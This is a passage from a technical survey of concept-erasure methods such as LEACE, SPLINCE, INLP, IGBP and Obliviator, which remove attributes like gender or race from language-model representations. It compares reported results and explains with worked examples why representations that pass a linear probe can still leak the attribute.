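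Suppose the covariance with the main task in the two-dimensional example points along (1, 1). Mean projection turns this direction into (0, 1), and LEACE turns it into (0.8, 1). SPLINCE must preserve this direction, so it maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$. The expected squared change is 1.40, only slightly more than LEACE's 1.36.

If the covariance points along (3, 1) instead, closer to the direction SPLINCE must delete, the new vector is $(3x_2, x_2)$ and the change is 6.2, twice the change from replacing every vector with zeros. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule that removing one direction while keeping another intact must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. This factor grows without limit as the directions align.

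Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small. In the example, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all leave exactly the information in $x_2$, and a refitted classifier can rescale it as needed. The small edit therefore has an advantage over mean projection only if the later layers stay as they are or if regularisation discourages rescaling.

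Their results on all 28 professions, with a BERT fine-tuned to predict them, fit the theory. Each cell gives profession accuracy and the TPR gap:

| Projection | Original classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3%, 0.142 | 81.6%, 0.142 |
| SAL | 78.4%, 0.133 | 81.5%, 0.129 |
| LEACE | 81.1%, 0.121 | 81.6%, 0.131 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1%, 0.124 | 81.6%, 0.133 |

SAL lowered accuracy by three points with the original classifier, but not at all after refitting. None of the projections reduced the gap by much, and neither did R-LACE on fine-tuned vectors.

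SPLINCE has an advantage when the attribute and the main task are strongly correlated. Holstege and colleagues reduced the dataset to professors and non-professors and made gender match the label in up to 90% of the training examples. At 90%, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance with the main task and SAL kept 0.1%. On test data without the correlation, a classifier refitted with regularisation did better after SPLINCE than after LEACE or SAL, and the gap grew as the correlation in the training data increased. The gap disappeared as they weakened the regularisation.

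Refitting is often impractical for language models, so the choice of projection matters more for them. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word was "he" rather than "she". They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes about professions such as "plumber" but keep the influence of factual gender in words such as "waitress". Before projection, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 in Llama 2 7B. After projection with SAL, LEACE or SPLINCE, the factor was between 0.79 and 0.85. The factor for factual gender changed from 15.7 to 5.9 with SAL, 12.1 with LEACE and 24.3 with SPLINCE.

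SPLINCE therefore protected the factual signal best but also exaggerated it, so preserving a covariance evidently does not preserve a model's behaviour. When the researchers edited the last nine layers in turn, the factual factor rose to 78. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing the last layer lowered the factor from 19.0 to 13.4, although the researchers describe the signal as preserved or increased.

The same exaggeration appears in photographs. When Holstege and colleagues used SPLINCE to remove smiles from the pixels of portraits while preserving glasses, the method darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened that area for people without them.

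### Erasing at every layer

A model may restore deleted information in its later layers, as BERT did in the amnesic probing experiments. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE throughout the network. They fit LEACE to the first layer's vectors, use it to edit them, pass the edited vectors to the next layer, and repeat. Fitting LEACE for all layers on the unedited model might not work, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers compute.

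INLP changes the representation more than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove 18 parts of speech from a single layer of BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE needed to delete only 17. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part-of-speech information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because LEACE deleted far fewer dimensions.

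They then scrubbed parts of speech from every layer of seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). In the control condition they deleted equally many random directions. These are the results for four of the models:

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
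| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL would have overstated this reliance because it also damages other information. The comparison with SAL supports the case for small edits. But LEACE probably overstates the reliance too. After scrubbing, both Pythia models in the table did worse than a baseline that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to match that baseline.

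One cause may be that the edited vectors are unlike those the later layers were trained on. LEACE can also make individual vectors longer, as when it moves (0, 1) to (0.8, 1). In early experiments, the vectors at some layers grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing LEACE with SAL's projection wherever the total variance would otherwise have increased. Any such mixture still guards the attribute because both projections delete the same directions.

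## Can erasure resist nonlinear probes, or work without attribute labels?

LEACE and similar projections make the groups' average vectors equal, which prevents only linear probes from telling the groups apart. Suppose men's vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and women's on a circle of radius 2. Both groups average (0, 0), yet the rule $x_1^2 + x_2^2 > 2$ identifies every woman. With real word vectors, a small neural network could still distinguish male-biased from female-biased words with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP.

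To defeat every probe, an edit must make the vectors statistically independent of the attribute. This means the whole distribution of vectors, not just its average, must be the same in each group.

### Erasure with kernels

A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as if each vector $x$ had been mapped to a much longer one, $\phi(x)$. If $\phi(x)$ contains the squares $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, a linear probe on $\phi(x)$ can apply the rule for the two circles. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, the researchers therefore moved R-LACE's game between a projection and a linear probe into this larger space:

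1. They approximated $\phi(x)$ with 1,024 numbers, because the cost of the exact game grows with the fourth power of the number of examples.
2. They used R-LACE to delete one direction.
3. They trained a neural network to turn each original vector into a new one of the same length, whose $\phi$ comes close to the projected version.

They tested this on GloVe word vectors, where every kind of probe had initially predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy:

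| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe with other settings | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 97% |

Neither the nonlinear kernels nor mixtures of kernels protected against the neural network better than the linear kernel did. Even the sigmoid kernel's 49% is unimpressive, because the sigmoid probe fell to 49% whichever kernel the researchers used for erasure.

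A one-dimensional example shows why protection does not transfer from one kernel to another. Men's vectors are −1 or 1 with equal probability. Women's are 0 half of the time, and $\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$ a quarter of the time each. In both groups $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 1, so by the equal-means theorem no linear probe on $x$ and $x^2$ has a lower loss than a constant guess. But $(x^2-1)^2$ is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman, and a probe with a kernel of degree 4 can use it. Erasure equalises the averages of only those features that its own kernel makes available.

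### Moving vectors onto a neural network's boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, replaced the fixed kernel with a trained neural network. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a network $f$ that guesses one group when $f(x)$ is positive and the other when it is negative. It then moves each vector towards the boundary, where $f(x) = 0$:

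$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

If $f$ is linear, this is exactly one step of INLP. In the example with two circles, take $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2$. A man at (1, 0) and a woman at (2, 0) both move to (1.5, 0). Every vector ends up on a circle of radius 1.5, which erases gender but preserves the vector's angle.

In IGBP the step grows with $f(x)$. Following the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss would work less well. That gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct group, so the vectors that reveal gender most clearly would hardly move. IGBP's formula also doesn't include the person's gender, so it works on new inputs without labels.

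A real network is only linear in a small region around each vector, so a step can miss the boundary, and a new network may find a different one. IGBP therefore repeats the procedure with newly trained networks. In these results, the probes are nonlinear and the biography vectors come from a frozen BERT:

| | Original | INLP | Kernelized erasure | IGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, gender probe | 100% | 94.4% | 96.2% | 69.9% |
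| Biographies, gender probe | 99.3% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| Biographies, profession accuracy | 79.9% | 75.7% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| DIAL tweets, race probe | 75.7% | 62.3% | 73.6% | 56.5% |
| DIAL tweets, sentiment accuracy | 73.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

IGBP removed far more than the earlier methods, with little loss of performance on the main task. Still, 70% accuracy for a gender probe is well above the roughly 54% that always guessing "man" would achieve on the biographies. Iskander and colleagues also note that the method depends on how good its probes are and that running every input through a series of networks takes time.

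### Spreading the groups out

Other methods train the edit without a probe. FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), uses a quantity from information theory called the rate. *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2022) defines it as the smallest number of bits per vector needed to encode a set of vectors with a permitted error $\epsilon$. For $n$ vectors of length $d$, stored as the columns of a matrix $V$, it is

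$$R(V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,VV^\top\right)$$

Vectors have a higher rate the more widely they are scattered. FaRM trains a network to raise the rate within each protected group, so that members of a group no longer lie close together.

KRaM, from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), extends the idea to attributes with continuous values, such as age. A matrix $K$ records how similar each pair of people is in the attribute. With $X$ as the original vectors and $V$ as the edited ones, KRaM maximises an objective that *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives as

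$$R(V \mid K) - \lambda\,\lvert R(V) - R(X) \rvert$$

The first term scatters people with similar attribute values. The second keeps the overall rate near its original value, so that training can't succeed just by expanding the whole space.

No theory guides the choice of network for these methods. FaRM's developers found by trial that four layers were enough for word vectors and biographies, but the DIAL tweets needed seven. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, raise the more basic objection that invertible functions remove no information, and the functions FaRM and KRaM learn are invertible, becoming nearly non-invertible only through training.

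### Matching the groups' distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, is an orthogonal projection, so nobody can undo it. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Training then searches for the projection that makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

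Here $a$ and $a'$ are the projected vectors of two random members of one group, $b$ and $b'$ are those of two random members of the other, and $k$ is a kernel. The MMD is zero if vectors are, on average, as similar across groups as within them. It is the distance between the groups' averages in the kernel's larger space, so requiring it to be zero generalises the condition behind LEACE. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict the group better than chance.

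Training only approaches this state and may leave a small difference between the ordinary averages, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a two-stage version that first applies LEACE's deletion.

A projection can only remove whole directions. Projecting the two circles onto any line leaves women's values spread twice as widely as men's, so a projection would have to delete both dimensions to hide gender. IGBP could keep the angle because it moves each vector differently.

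### Obliviator

The method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) penalises nonlinear dependence directly. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for an edited vector $v$ and attribute $z$ is

$$\text{HSIC}(v, z) = \lVert \text{Cov}(\phi(v), \psi(z)) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the long feature vectors of two kernels. LEACE makes the covariance between the attribute and the vector itself zero, whereas HSIC also counts the covariance with its nonlinear features. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if $v$ and $z$ are independent.

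Obliviator alternates between training an encoder to produce new vectors and solving an eigenvalue problem in the kernel's space. Both steps reduce the new vectors' dependence on the attribute while rewarding dependence on the original vectors. A supervised version also rewards dependence on the main-task label. An encoder with too little training loses useful information, while one trained too long before erasure starts can produce vectors so irregular that smooth kernels no longer constrain them well.

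### An autoencoder that receives the attribute

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC in a simpler way. An encoder $e$ compresses each vector $x$ into a code $v = e(x)$ of 512 numbers. A decoder $d$ receives the code *and the attribute* and tries to reconstruct $x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), z) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x), z)$$

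averaged over the data in the first term. Because the decoder learns the person's gender separately, the code doesn't have to contain it, and the second term penalises the code if it does. In the example with two circles, an ideal code would be the angle, and the decoder could add the radius from the gender. After training, the code replaces the original vector. Computing it requires no attribute label.

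The guarantee covers the ideal case, in which reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute. Let $I$ be mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, and let $H$ be entropy, the number of bits that remain unknown. Since the code is computed from $x$ and independent of $z$,

$$I(x; v) = H(x \mid z) - H(x \mid v, z)$$

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. The code then holds all the information in $x$ apart from the attribute, and no code independent of the attribute could hold more. Independence already means that no probe can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. The proof shows that reconstruction is the right way to preserve the rest of the information. Obliviator instead raises the HSIC between old and new vectors, which is less reliable because rescaling the new vectors changes HSIC but not the information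 they hold. Obliviator normalises its vectors, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Simai and colleagues also assume that $x$ consists of the attribute and remaining content $u$ that is independent of it. This is false for biographies, where the remaining content includes the profession and most nurses are women. To see how much this matters, they generated artificial data in which $u$ had three numbers, and made the attribute depend more and more on the first. As the dependence grew, probes stayed at chance and the code kept the other two numbers almost perfectly, but the first became gradually harder to recover. Violating the assumption therefore seems to remove useful information without exposing the attribute, at least in data this simple.

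On *Bias in Bios*, they compared the two methods at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. The last column covers Obliviator's versions without and with profession labels:

| Source of the vectors | Gender probe | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
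| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder used no profession labels and still did better than both versions. Accuracy with BERT's original vectors was 80.5%, so removing almost all gender information lowered it by about 6 points. The Llama result looks best, but its code also retained the most gender information. For every method, the researchers report the best of five training runs, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

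On the DIAL tweets, the autoencoder clearly beat the version of Obliviator without task labels. It matched the supervised version on predicting mentions, and beat it on sentiment when race leakage was low. Three other kinds of probe recovered race from the sentiment codes with 62.4% to 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for always guessing the more common label. On the mention codes, they reached 52.9% to 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for the same baseline.

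A permutation test showed that some dependence remained between the codes and the race labels. The test compares their HSIC with its value after the labels are shuffled. On 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, it never detected dependence. On 20 samples of 5,000, it detected dependence 13 times for mentions and 10 times for sentiment, when about one false alarm would be expected. The codes therefore did not satisfy the theorem's condition, although they came much closer than BERT's original vectors, for which the test detected dependence every time.

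The decoder can also steer vectors by combining their codes with the opposite gender. A gender probe assigns the resulting vectors to the new gender more than 99% of the time. When the decoder converted all BERT vectors to one gender, a new probe still predicted professions with 80% accuracy. Those vectors cannot contain any information about the profession that was not in the code, so this result is hard to reconcile with the 74% in the table. Simai and colleagues may have used a weaker penalty for steering, in which case that code would retain more information about gender.

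### How far can nonlinear erasure go?

Belrose and colleagues, who developed LEACE, conjectured that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general if it must leave the rest of the representation intact. The autoencoder does not refute this. Its guarantee assumes that training reaches an ideal state, which it may not. In the experiments, the autoencoder lost some accuracy and left a detectable trace of race. Still, its results show that nonlinear erasure can do much less damage on these datasets than Obliviator's results suggested.

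Some limits would hold even with unlimited computing power. *SoFaiR* (2022) describes a trade-off curve on which a representation that preserves more of the input also reveals more about the sensitive attribute. This trade-off disappears in the special case that Simai and colleagues assume, where the content is independent of that attribute.

When the attribute and the main task are correlated, erasure also limits accuracy. In the skewed version of DIAL, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English. If the vectors are independent of dialect, a classifier must label the same share $p$ of both groups as happy. It then gets at least $|0.8 - p|$ of the first group and $|0.2 - p|$ of the second wrong. These errors add up to at least 0.6, so with groups of equal size, accuracy cannot exceed 70% with any erasure method. Without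 erasure, Ravfogel and colleagues' classifier reached 84% on these tweets.

### Using profiles in place of labels

All these methods require an attribute label for each training example. Companies often lack these labels, or may not be allowed to collect them. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the labels with what users write about themselves. Their task was to predict whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, had received a good score.

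Their method, H-SAL, is a version of SAL that uses profile texts in place of attribute labels. With $x_i$ as the vector of an answer and $h_i$ as the vector of its author's profile text, H-SAL computes

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^\top$$

and deletes the 50 directions in which the answers covary most with the profiles. The method is linear, so it offers no protection against nonlinear probes. It can only work if the profiles reveal the attribute. Probes on the profile vectors predicted a user's gender with 62% to 75% accuracy and country, out of five, with 48% to 67%.

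The researchers measured the gap in true positive rates between groups of users, averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For more than two groups, they use twice the standard deviation of the groups' rates. These are six of their twenty combinations:

| Attribute and forum | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 0.115 | 0.108 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
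| Country, Mathematics | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Country, English | 0.101 | 0.092 | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| Reputation, Stack Overflow | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Engagement, English | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| Gender, Super User | 0.116 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.104 |

Profiles worked about as well as labels for reputation, and better for country on the two technical forums. On the English-language forum, the country average combines a fall in the gap from 0.130 to 0.063 with BERT and a rise from 0.065 to 0.109 with Llama. The gender results are too uncertain to interpret. On the English-language forum, the 95% interval for the gap was about 0.04 to 0.19 before erasure and 0.03 to 0.19 afterwards.

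Part of H-SAL's advantage comes from deleting more directions than SAL, which normally deletes only as many as it can identify from the labels. When H-SAL deleted just five, its gap for country on Stack Overflow was 0.032, about the same as SAL's. Deleting 50 also lowers accuracy. On the Mathematics forum, accuracy in the country test fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, a loss of more than a third of the classifier's lead over guessing.

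Shao and colleagues justify the use of profiles with a bound. If a profile feature has a correlation of $a$ with the answer vectors and $b$ with the attribute, and no correlation is negative, then the answers and the attribute must have a correlation of at least

$$\max\{0,\; ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\}$$

If two of the correlations are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62, but if they are only 0.7, the third may not even be positive. The bound therefore gives little assurance unless the profiles are very informative, and the support for H-SAL comes from the experiments.

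### Using only the main-task labels

Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, use neither attribute labels nor profiles. While a model learns to predict professions, for example, they add a penalty for the distance between each vector $v_i$ and the centre $c_{y_i}$ of its class:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert v_i - c_{y_i} \rVert + L_{\text{centres}}$$

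The last term also trains the classifier to recognise the centres, which protects accuracy. If every nurse's vector lay exactly at the centre for nurses, it would carry no information about gender beyond the fact that most nurses are women.

The researchers deleted explicit signs of the attributes, such as pronouns, from the texts. They then compared their method with adversarial training that did use attribute labels. The figures are for nonlinear probes on BERT and count each group equally, so chance is 50% for gender and race and 20% for the five age groups:

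| Data and attribute | No debiasing | Adversary, with labels | Low variance, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 67.0% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Hate-speech tweets, race | 93.3% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| PAN16 tweets, gender | 70.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% |
| PAN16 tweets, age | 42.4% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

Accuracy on the main task changed by less than 2 points in each case. The method handles all attributes at once because it doesn't target any particular one. It discards whatever doesn't help predict the class, so the resulting vectors are of little use for other tasks. Pulling vectors closer together also doesn't necessarily remove the differences between them, so a probe that first magnified those differences might recover more.

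Masoudian et al. and Shao et al. both needed attribute labels to check whether their methods worked. A developer without labels could apply either method but could not measure the result, which matters because the gap can grow, as it did with Llama on the English forum. To check, the developer would only need to collect labels for a test set, which takes far fewer labels than training does.

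## Why can a representation that passes the probe still leak?

A linear probe that scores at chance shows only that a linear classifier trained on all the examples cannot predict the attribute directly. Nonlinear classifiers often still can, but leaks can also occur without them. The probe that guided the erasure may have relied on the wrong features, or a later classifier may separate the groups again as it learns its own task. The groups may also still differ among people with the same main-task label, such as nurses.

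### Probes that borrow from the main task

INLP deletes whatever its probes use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for gender may use features of the main task even when it gains no accuracy from them. They chose conditions that favour the probe:

- The representation keeps the attribute and the main task in separate coordinates.
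- The attribute's own coordinates are enough for a linear boundary to predict it perfectly.
- The boundary passes through the origin, and the probe maximises its margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. SVMs do this, and logistic regression approaches it if training continues long enough.
- A probe restricted to the attribute's coordinates would have certain examples nearest to its boundary. Among those examples, the main-task coordinates also separate the two groups.

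Under these conditions, the probe always gives the main-task coordinates some weight, because tilting the boundary slightly towards them moves it away from the nearest examples. All other examples are far enough away that a small tilt does no harm.

An invented example has four equally common kinds of people, each with one number for gender and one for profession:

| Person | Original vector | After one step of INLP | After mean projection |
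|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Woman, other profession | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Man, other profession | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The first number alone identifies gender with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1) also identifies it perfectly and has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible, so the probe weights both numbers equally. When INLP deletes that direction, the second number becomes half the difference between profession and gender. A profession classifier that reads only this number was right about everyone before the deletion. Afterwards, it still recognises the male nurse but cannot distinguish the female nurse from the man who is not a nurse. The deletion also leaves enough gender information for a new probe to identify gender correctly 75% of the time.

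Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, INLP's first step always mixes the two kinds of features, as here, unless the probe used only main-task features. In that case, the step damages those features and leaves the attribute untouched. Later steps can't repair the damage, and enough of them can delete everything, as can happen with any method that keeps deleting directions. In practice, then, it matters when INLP stops.

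### Erasing an attribute that the classifier ignored

Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that did not use the attribute, because each was trained only on examples with the same value of it. Erasing the attribute should then leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

They used three real datasets with vectors from RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT. In the first, the main task was to recognise contradictions between sentences, and the attribute to erase was negation words. The other two were the PAN16 tweets, where the task was to detect mentions and the attribute was gender, and the DIAL tweets, where the task was to detect sentiment and the attribute was race. In a fourth, synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the attribute was sentence length. They varied how often the attribute matched the main-task label, from 50% (no association) to 99%, then ran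 20 rounds of INLP and kept the main classifier frozen.

On the synthetic data, accuracy fell from about 100% to 50% at every level of association, and fell faster when the association was stronger. With any association, accuracy eventually fell to chance for the contradiction classifier and below 60% for both tweet classifiers.

Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy. On the synthetic data with an 80% match, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, INLP had made the classifier depend on sentence length, which it had previously ignored. Changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

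The frozen classifier makes these results look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use, since users of INLP usually refit the last layer. "Null It Out," the paper that introduced INLP, also trained each probe on a single profession or sentiment class, so the probe had less to gain from the association between the class and the protected attribute. But when the main-task label predicts gender, a gender probe trained on all classes together only falls to chance once INLP has also removed the features that predict the label. INLP must then either leave gender detectable or remove those features, and refitting the last layer doesn't avoid that choice.

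The experiments also count against amnesic probing with INLP, because performance dropped although the classifier had not used the attribute.

### The same problem with an adversary

Kumar and colleagues study adversarial training of a linear layer on top of frozen vectors. If the attribute matches the main-task label among the hardest examples to classify, some layer keeps part of the attribute's features yet gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as a layer that removes them all. The leaky layer also has a wider margin on the main task, and training favors it under one further assumption about the hardest examples.

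To measure whether a classifier $f$ relies on the attribute, they look at the examples that go against the association, such as male nurses in data where most nurses are women. They compare its accuracy on these examples with that of a clean classifier that ignores the attribute:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}\,\right|$$

If the clean classifier labels 80% of such examples correctly and $f$ labels 60% correctly, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score for contradictions, but the score stayed well above zero. It made no significant difference on either set of tweets. On the synthetic data, the score was zero with ordinary training and worse with adversarial training.

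A classifier can get a high score without using the attribute. One that guesses at random also does badly on these examples, so damage to the main task can raise the score too. The synthetic experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers could change the attribute in the text and see whether the prediction changed.

### What better erasers avoid

Mean projection solves the example with the nurses. The women's average is (2, 0) and the men's is (−2, 0), so projecting out the difference between them removes the gender coordinate and leaves profession unchanged. Methods based on averages or covariances use every example, whereas a maximum-margin probe depends only on the few nearest its boundary.

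*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* shows how much this can matter in a real model. It repeats the amnesic probing tests on BERT, which predicted 94.1% of the words correctly before any deletion. The table gives the percentage BERT still predicted correctly afterwards.

| Deleted property | INLP | As many random directions as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
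|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech (45 kinds) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

INLP deleted between 240 and 779 directions, while mean projection and LEACE needed 12 to 45. Deleting 12 to 45 random directions left accuracy at about 94%. When the researchers gave BERT the correct grammatical labels back, accuracy returned to almost 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical relations after INLP. The gap of about 10 points suggests that INLP had also removed other information that BERT needed.

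When gender and profession are correlated, these methods can't avoid removing some information about profession. Suppose nine in ten women in the example are nurses and nine in ten men are not. The averages become (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.2, −0.8), so mean projection deletes the direction (3, 2), which partly encodes profession. LEACE deletes the same direction, although it places the resulting vectors differently.

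One response is to estimate the attribute's directions and the main task's together, as *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) does. This keeps more of the information needed for the main task, but according to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, it gives up linear guardedness. SPLINCE, from the latter paper, keeps that guarantee. On toxic comments in three languages, as on the biographies, its advantage over LEACE and SAL with a regularised classifier grew as the association between label and attribute strengthened. This included the combination of the two that the classifier served worst.

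### Three classes can undo the erasure

Even when erasure succeeds, a classifier trained on the erased vectors may still reveal the attribute. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) study this for log-linear classifiers, which compute one linear score per class and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

Take a representation that is a single number $x$. Everyone in group A has 0, while half of group B has −1 and the other half has 1. Both groups average 0, so by the equal-means theorem no linear probe has a lower loss than a constant guess. Now let a classifier choose between the classes "left", "middle" and "right" using the scores $-2x$, $1$ and $2x$:

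| $x$ | Group | Scores | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | B | 2, 1, −2 | Left |
| 0 | A | 0, 1, 0 | Middle |
| 1 | B | −2, 1, 2 | Right |

The predicted class reveals the group with certainty. The scores still satisfy the guarantee because they average (0, 1, 0) in both groups. The leak comes from picking the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. *LEACE* acknowledges this in a footnote and adds that feeding one classifier's output into another is no longer a linear setup.

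Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose linear boundaries divide the space into $K$ regions, and everyone within a region has the same value of the attribute. Then some $K$-class classifier reveals the attribute almost perfectly, even if the vectors are guarded against every log-linear probe.

They looked for such classifiers on *Bias in Bios*, after using R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors. Direct linear probes for gender did at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained two linear classifiers together, one to sort the biographies into a given number of classes and one to guess gender from the class. With four to eight classes, the second classifier recovered gender almost perfectly.

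The experiment tested a worst case, because the classes did not have to mean anything. Together, the two classifiers are in effect a small neural network, and it was already known that such networks can recover gender after linear erasure. The experiment adds evidence that a softmax classifier with 28 professions has enough classes to leak gender. It does not show that a classifier trained to predict professions would leak it.

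### When a yes-or-no classifier is safe

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a classifier with only two classes can be safe, but their theorem needs particular assumptions:

- The attribute has two values.
- The classifier makes its decision by comparing a linear score of the erased vector with a threshold, and no vector lies exactly on the boundary.
- The vectors are guarded against *discretised* log-linear probes. Such a probe outputs only two probabilities, $\delta$ on one side of its boundary and $1-\delta$ on the other, with $\delta$ fixed in advance. Guarded means that no such probe lowers the cross-entropy loss by $\varepsilon$ or more compared with the best constant guess of the same kind.
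- Whoever tries to infer the attribute from the decision also uses a discretised probe.

The decision then leaks less than $\varepsilon$, because a discretised probe applied to a thresholded decision is equivalent to a discretised probe on the original vector. If the decision leaked more, a probe on the vector would have detected it.

A second result uses accuracy and is easier to apply. Assume that the two groups are equally large and that no linear rule guesses the group with an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ or more. Let a classifier say yes to a share $r_1$ of one group and $r_0$ of the other. Anyone could use its answer as a guess about the group and be right with probability

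$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|r_1 - r_0|}{2}$$

so the two rates must differ by less than $2\varepsilon$. (Ravfogel and colleagues add up the differences for "yes" and "no", which gives their bound of $4\varepsilon$.) The groups need to be balanced overall but not within each class.

Equal averages satisfy neither set of assumptions. In the example with 0, −1 and 1, the rule "yes if $x > 0.5$" selects half of group B and nobody from group A. Everyone who gets a yes is therefore in group B, and guessing the group from the answer is right 75% of the time if the groups are equally large. This does not contradict the theorem, because the vectors were never guarded in the sense it requires. A discretised probe could have used the same threshold. The vectors are guarded in the sense that LEACE guarantees, which covers convex losses but not accuracy. *LEACE* also lists statistical parity for every linear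 classifier as a consequence of equal averages, but that can only refer to a classifier's average score, not to its yes-or-no decisions.

Guaranteeing this for decisions therefore requires measuring the accuracy of the best threshold as well as the loss of a trained probe. The researchers tested 15 pairs of professions in the biographies, such as physician and nurse. A two-class rule designed to reveal gender still recovered a little gender information on new data, and ordinary profession classifiers leaked significantly less.

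### Hiding a group overall reveals it within each class

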